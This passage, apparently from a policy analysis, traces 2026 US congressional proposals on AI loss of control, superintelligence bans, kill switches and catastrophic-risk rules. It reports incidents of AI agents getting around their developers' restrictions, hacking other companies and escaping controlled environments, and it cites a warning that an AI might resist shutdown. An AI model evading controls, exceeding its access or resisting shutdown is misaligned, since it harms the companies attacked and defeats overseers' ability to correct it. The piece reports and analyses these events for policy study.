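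Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese companies carried on, the pause might only change which country built superintelligence first. Sanders's answer was a treaty, but a treaty could take years, while the pause would begin immediately. The objection is stronger if the makers of superintelligence could control it, because coming second might then be disastrous for the United States. If nobody could control it, coming first would be no better than coming second, and a pause would at least remove some of the competitors.

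The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously, but its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out that regulators would have to decide how much improvement, across how many abilities, is unacceptable. We think this is the hardest practical problem with the ban, because computers already exceed people at many tasks and a company threatened with dissolution would contest every test that put its model above the limit.

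President Trump opposed the idea. He told the United Nations on September 22 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. He seems to have meant AI in general, so a politician's use of the word "superintelligence" is an even less reliable sign of what they fear than it was in 2025.

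The bill had no realistic chance of passing a Republican Congress six weeks before an election, so Sanders risked less by introducing it than its text might suggest. He also had an electoral purpose. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a priority for potential presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and quoted Sanders as saying that candidates had "got to start talking about it now".

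Sanders kept raising the issue after the election, calling AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech on December 2, 2026, almost a year after his first one. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he listed threats to jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and said that the future of the human race was an even bigger worry. In 2025 he had consistently put jobs and billionaires first. He was now much more confident that the danger was real, but he still relied on Hinton to support the claim. He told listeners not to take his opinion because "I am not an expert", and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction.

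### The other members who spoke in 2025

In 2026, as in his 2025 speeches, Murphy raised jobs and chatbots first. He joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. His office quoted him as saying that AI could destroy millions of jobs, addict children to harmful chatbots, raise utility bills and deepen loneliness, but he did not mention loss of control. Four other Democratic senators cosponsored the bill, and Don Beyer and Ted Lieu were among the sponsors of the House version.

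The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Murphy sponsored with Hawley, comes closer to his 2025 statement about machines that their makers could not control. Crowell & Moring says the bill would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Liability might make companies more careful with systems they don't fully control. But lawsuits come after the damage and require working courts, so the bill would do little about extinction. It fits well with Murphy's November 2025 prediction that AI-run cyberattacks were "going to destroy us".

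Hawley moved further from his 2025 themes than Murphy did. Besides this bill, he published the June essay, warning in its title that AI would control us. In September, he and Blumenthal signed a letter pressing for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act because of "rogue AI agent swarms". Hawley had described AI as a tool of the elite at the 2025 conference, but by September 2026 he was also describing AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. In the letter, Blumenthal warned about loss of control more clearly than in anything he said when he launched the bill.

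Crowell & Moring reported that Lieu, one of the House members whose remarks are undated, planned to push for the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. It responds directly to loss of control. In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know the specific harm before legislating, and by late 2026 he had specific harms to point to. The bill's weakness is that a system capable of resisting its makers might also resist being shut down, as Hinton had warned at Georgetown.

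In November, Beyer and Nathaniel Moran became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, along with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that more than two dozen House members had joined. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it. The founders also want to preserve American leadership in AI, so joining doesn't imply a fear of extinction. But Beyer and Moran's decision to lead the caucus does suggest that Beyer's remark about a race to lose control and Moran's interest in research on controlling AI were more than passing. The Associated Press described the founders as three Democrats, but Moran is a Republican.

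We found no 2026 bill from Bill Foster about the deceptive AI he had warned about. Marjorie Taylor Greene resigned from the House in early January, so she did not vote on the year's AI bills. By September, Khanna was the senior Democrat on the select committee on China, a post Raja Krishnamoorthi had held at the time of the June 2025 hearing. We did not trace what Krishnamoorthi or Brad Sherman did about AI in 2026.

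### Action from members who had been silent or skeptical

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and by November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require companies to report AI incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

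That power is stronger than any in the Risk Evaluation Act. Obernolte may not have changed his mind much, though, since the government would step in only after it found a particular danger, which fits his earlier objection to licensing. In November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte favored a single federal framework and had not agreed to her changes.

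In the Senate, Cruz worked on a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. None of the three appears among the members who voiced fear of superintelligence in 2025. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a "duty of care". Such a duty can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, which may matter for loss of control. However, a company would only have to show that its precautions were reasonable, and nobody knows what precautions would be adequate against superintelligence.

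On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act on AI safety before the midterms had almost gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's opposition as an obstacle to consensus. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz complained about the continuing lack of a bipartisan agreement. A committee could therefore take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

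The table lists the main proposals we found on loss of control or catastrophic risk. It is probably incomplete because we relied on news reports and one law firm's survey.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who led it | What they had said in 2025 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Sanders feared loss of control; Casar not established | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
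| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Mostly jobs and corporate power; Murphy also endorsed a claim about control | Allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Alarm about AI, but undated | Require a way to shut systems down |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna | Raised AI safety at a hearing | Prohibit self-improving models until safeguards exist |
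| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Obernolte was a skeptic; nothing found from Trahan | Allow emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Senate talks | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | No fear of superintelligence found | Perhaps impose a duty of care |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ), Mike Lawler (R-NY) | Nothing found | Publish voluntary standards for AI agents |
| Cantwell's policy framework | Maria Cantwell | Talked about consumers | Require reports when companies lose control of agents |

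Four of the eight proposals came from members in whom we found no sign of this concern in 2025, and only two were led by members who passed our strict test for that year. Only members with some earlier concern proposed outright prohibitions. The others relied on reporting, standards, reasonable precautions and emergency powers.

Members who wrote no bill also voiced concern. At a House roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the witnesses whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's House office, reprints an account of the session. Robert Atkinson, who founded ITIF, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Crane's remark was a question and wouldn't have counted under our rules for 2025,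 but it is one of the bluntest we found from any Republican member.

### Incidents or conviction?

The timing of these proposals helps distinguish what members already believed from what they learned from the year's events. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' computers. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that lawmakers were "jolted awake".

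Much of the activity followed within weeks. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill on September 3, the day Sanders announced his. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties asked House leaders that same month to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments. We doubt most of these members would have acted that month without the incidents.

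Sanders, by contrast, was already worried before the July attack. In December 2025 he asked how to stop AI from taking control of the planet, and in March 2026 he cited the safety of humanity. The incidents therefore can't explain his concern, but they probably help explain why he went from restricting data centers to banning superintelligence. His office devoted much of its September announcement to them and quoted the agents' messages to each other. Very few other members of Congress responded to the attack by proposing a ban. Sanders's earlier concern is the most likely reason he did, although his general hostility to the large technology companies must have made a ban easier to support.

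Obernolte's bill also predates July, so the summer's incidents can't explain it. Some lawmakers were already worried in April about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly bypass the defenses of banks and government agencies, and this concern may have influenced him. The incidents probably mattered more to Hawley and Murphy. Both had spoken mainly about jobs and corporate power in 2025, then backed a bill on rogue agents once such agents were in the news.

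Elections are a third explanation that is hard to separate from the other two. Khanna opposed Sanders's data-center moratorium in February, then cosponsored Sanders's much stronger ban and planned a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable safeguards. He may have learned from the summer's events, but he was also a possible presidential candidate in a party whose voters were turning against AI.

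### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity and land rather than superintelligence.

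The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in the autumn. As of early December, we had found no sign that it or the Risk Evaluation Act was about to pass. Unless Congress passes them in its last weeks, both bills will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, along with the FRONTIER Act and the data-center bill. TechRadar reported that Sanders would reintroduce his proposed ban in the new Congress.

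His position will be stronger there. The Associated Press expected him to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He could use it to hold hearings on AI and jobs. But a ban on superintelligence might well go to the Commerce Committee, where the Risk Evaluation Act went. Democrats also disagree on who should handle AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, while some incoming House committee leaders, wanting to protect their own powers, lobbied against a similar panel.

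A ban would also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators. We can name only a few Republicans in either chamber who have voiced a similar fear, and none who has endorsed the ban.

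A weaker law on catastrophic risk has better prospects. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, but in November he said he hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

Some new members have already gone further than most of the old ones. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned on a plan to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in the same state, called for a pause on AI development. Scott Wiener also won a House seat; he was not in the 2025 count because he was a California state senator then. He wants federal safety standards that independent experts would verify.
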